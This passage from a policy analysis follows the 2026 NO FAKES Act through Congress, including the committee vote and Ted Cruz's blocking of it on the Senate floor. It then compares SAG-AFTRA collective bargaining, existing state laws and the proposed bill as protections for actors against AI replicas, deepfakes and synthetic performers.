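The 2026 NO FAKES Act is the fourth version of the bill, counting a 2023 discussion draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. BillTrack50 lists its 16 Senate sponsors, eight Democrats and eight Republicans. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, although a few senators raised First Amendment concerns that they thought they could settle before a full vote.

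On 30 September Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the bill in the Senate, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it alone, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). One senator can block a bill brought up for unanimous consent, so this does not show that most senators oppose it. The bill was still not law in early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If it passed, it would take effect 180 days later and would not apply to anything people did before it became law, including the Cruise–Pitt video.

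### Bargaining compared with legislation

In March, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland called collective bargaining the fastest and most effective way to regulate AI. It has at least been faster than Congress, which has not passed any version of the NO FAKES Act. SAG-AFTRA has won two sets of AI terms from the studios since 2023.

It is doubtful that a union contract protects actors faster than anything else. Tennessee's governor proposed the ELVIS Act in January 2024 and signed it that March, in less time than the actors had spent on strike the year before. OpenAI promised stronger guardrails 20 days after releasing Sora 2, under pressure from the union, the talent agencies and Bryan Cranston. A company that wants Hollywood's goodwill can change its product faster than a union can negotiate a contract or a legislature can pass a law.

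How effective each approach is depends on who is using the AI:

| Who uses or supplies the AI | 2026 contract | Law in force | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signatory studio that copies an actor | Usually consent and pay, with arbitration | Right of publicity | At least $25,000 per film without authorization |
| A person who posts a fake | No protection | Right of publicity, limited by free expression | At least $5,000 per video |
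| A platform that hosts the fake | No protection | Little in California because of Section 230 | Removal after notice |
| The maker of a general-purpose model | No protection | Untested claims | Shielded |
| The maker of an app for copying named actors | No protection | Tennessee's law, among others | At least $25,000 per app if a company makes it |
| A producer outside the contract that uses a synthetic | No protection | Disclosure in New York advertising | No protection |

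Crabtree-Ireland is most clearly right about the studios. The contract sets a price for an actor's replica and requires studios to justify using a synthetic performer, and neither current law nor the NO FAKES Act would do that. Arbitration also means an extra doesn't have to hire a lawyer.

Even there, legislation could give actors more protection. An arbitrator cannot order a studio to remove a replica from a finished film, but a judge could under the NO FAKES Act, unless the studio persuaded the court that the actor had to use arbitration. The bill would also help if a studio put Cruise and Pitt in a film as themselves, which the 2023 definition of an independently created replica does not cover. The bill's exception for biographical works would not obviously cover an invented fistfight in a ruined city.

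Bargaining gives the union little power over ByteDance. Union members can stop work at a studio, but ByteDance can make Seedance videos without them. The union also could not easily get the studios to boycott the model, because federal labor law generally forbids an employer and a union to agree that the employer will stop using another company's products. The law does allow some clauses that preserve union members' work.

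Actors need legislation against fakes that individuals post, because the union cannot bargain with everyone with an internet connection. An agreement with the toolmaker is currently more promising than the bill for general-purpose models, since the company can block a request before the fake exists. The union's joint statement with OpenAI was an agreement of this kind, and the MPA's memorandum with ByteDance shows that ByteDance will negotiate. But a company may not keep a voluntary promise unless it has good reason to. A right that actors could enforce against toolmakers would give ByteDance a stronger reason to make such a promise to SAG-AFTRA and keep it.

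The largest gap is synthetic performers made outside the contract. A company that never signed with SAG-AFTRA can generate an entire cast of people who do not exist, as producers in China did, without copying anyone's likeness. The NO FAKES Act would not apply, because viewers could not identify a real person. The company would also owe nothing if a generated face resembled an unknown actor purely by coincidence. New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026, but an advertiser that does so can still use them without paying an actor.
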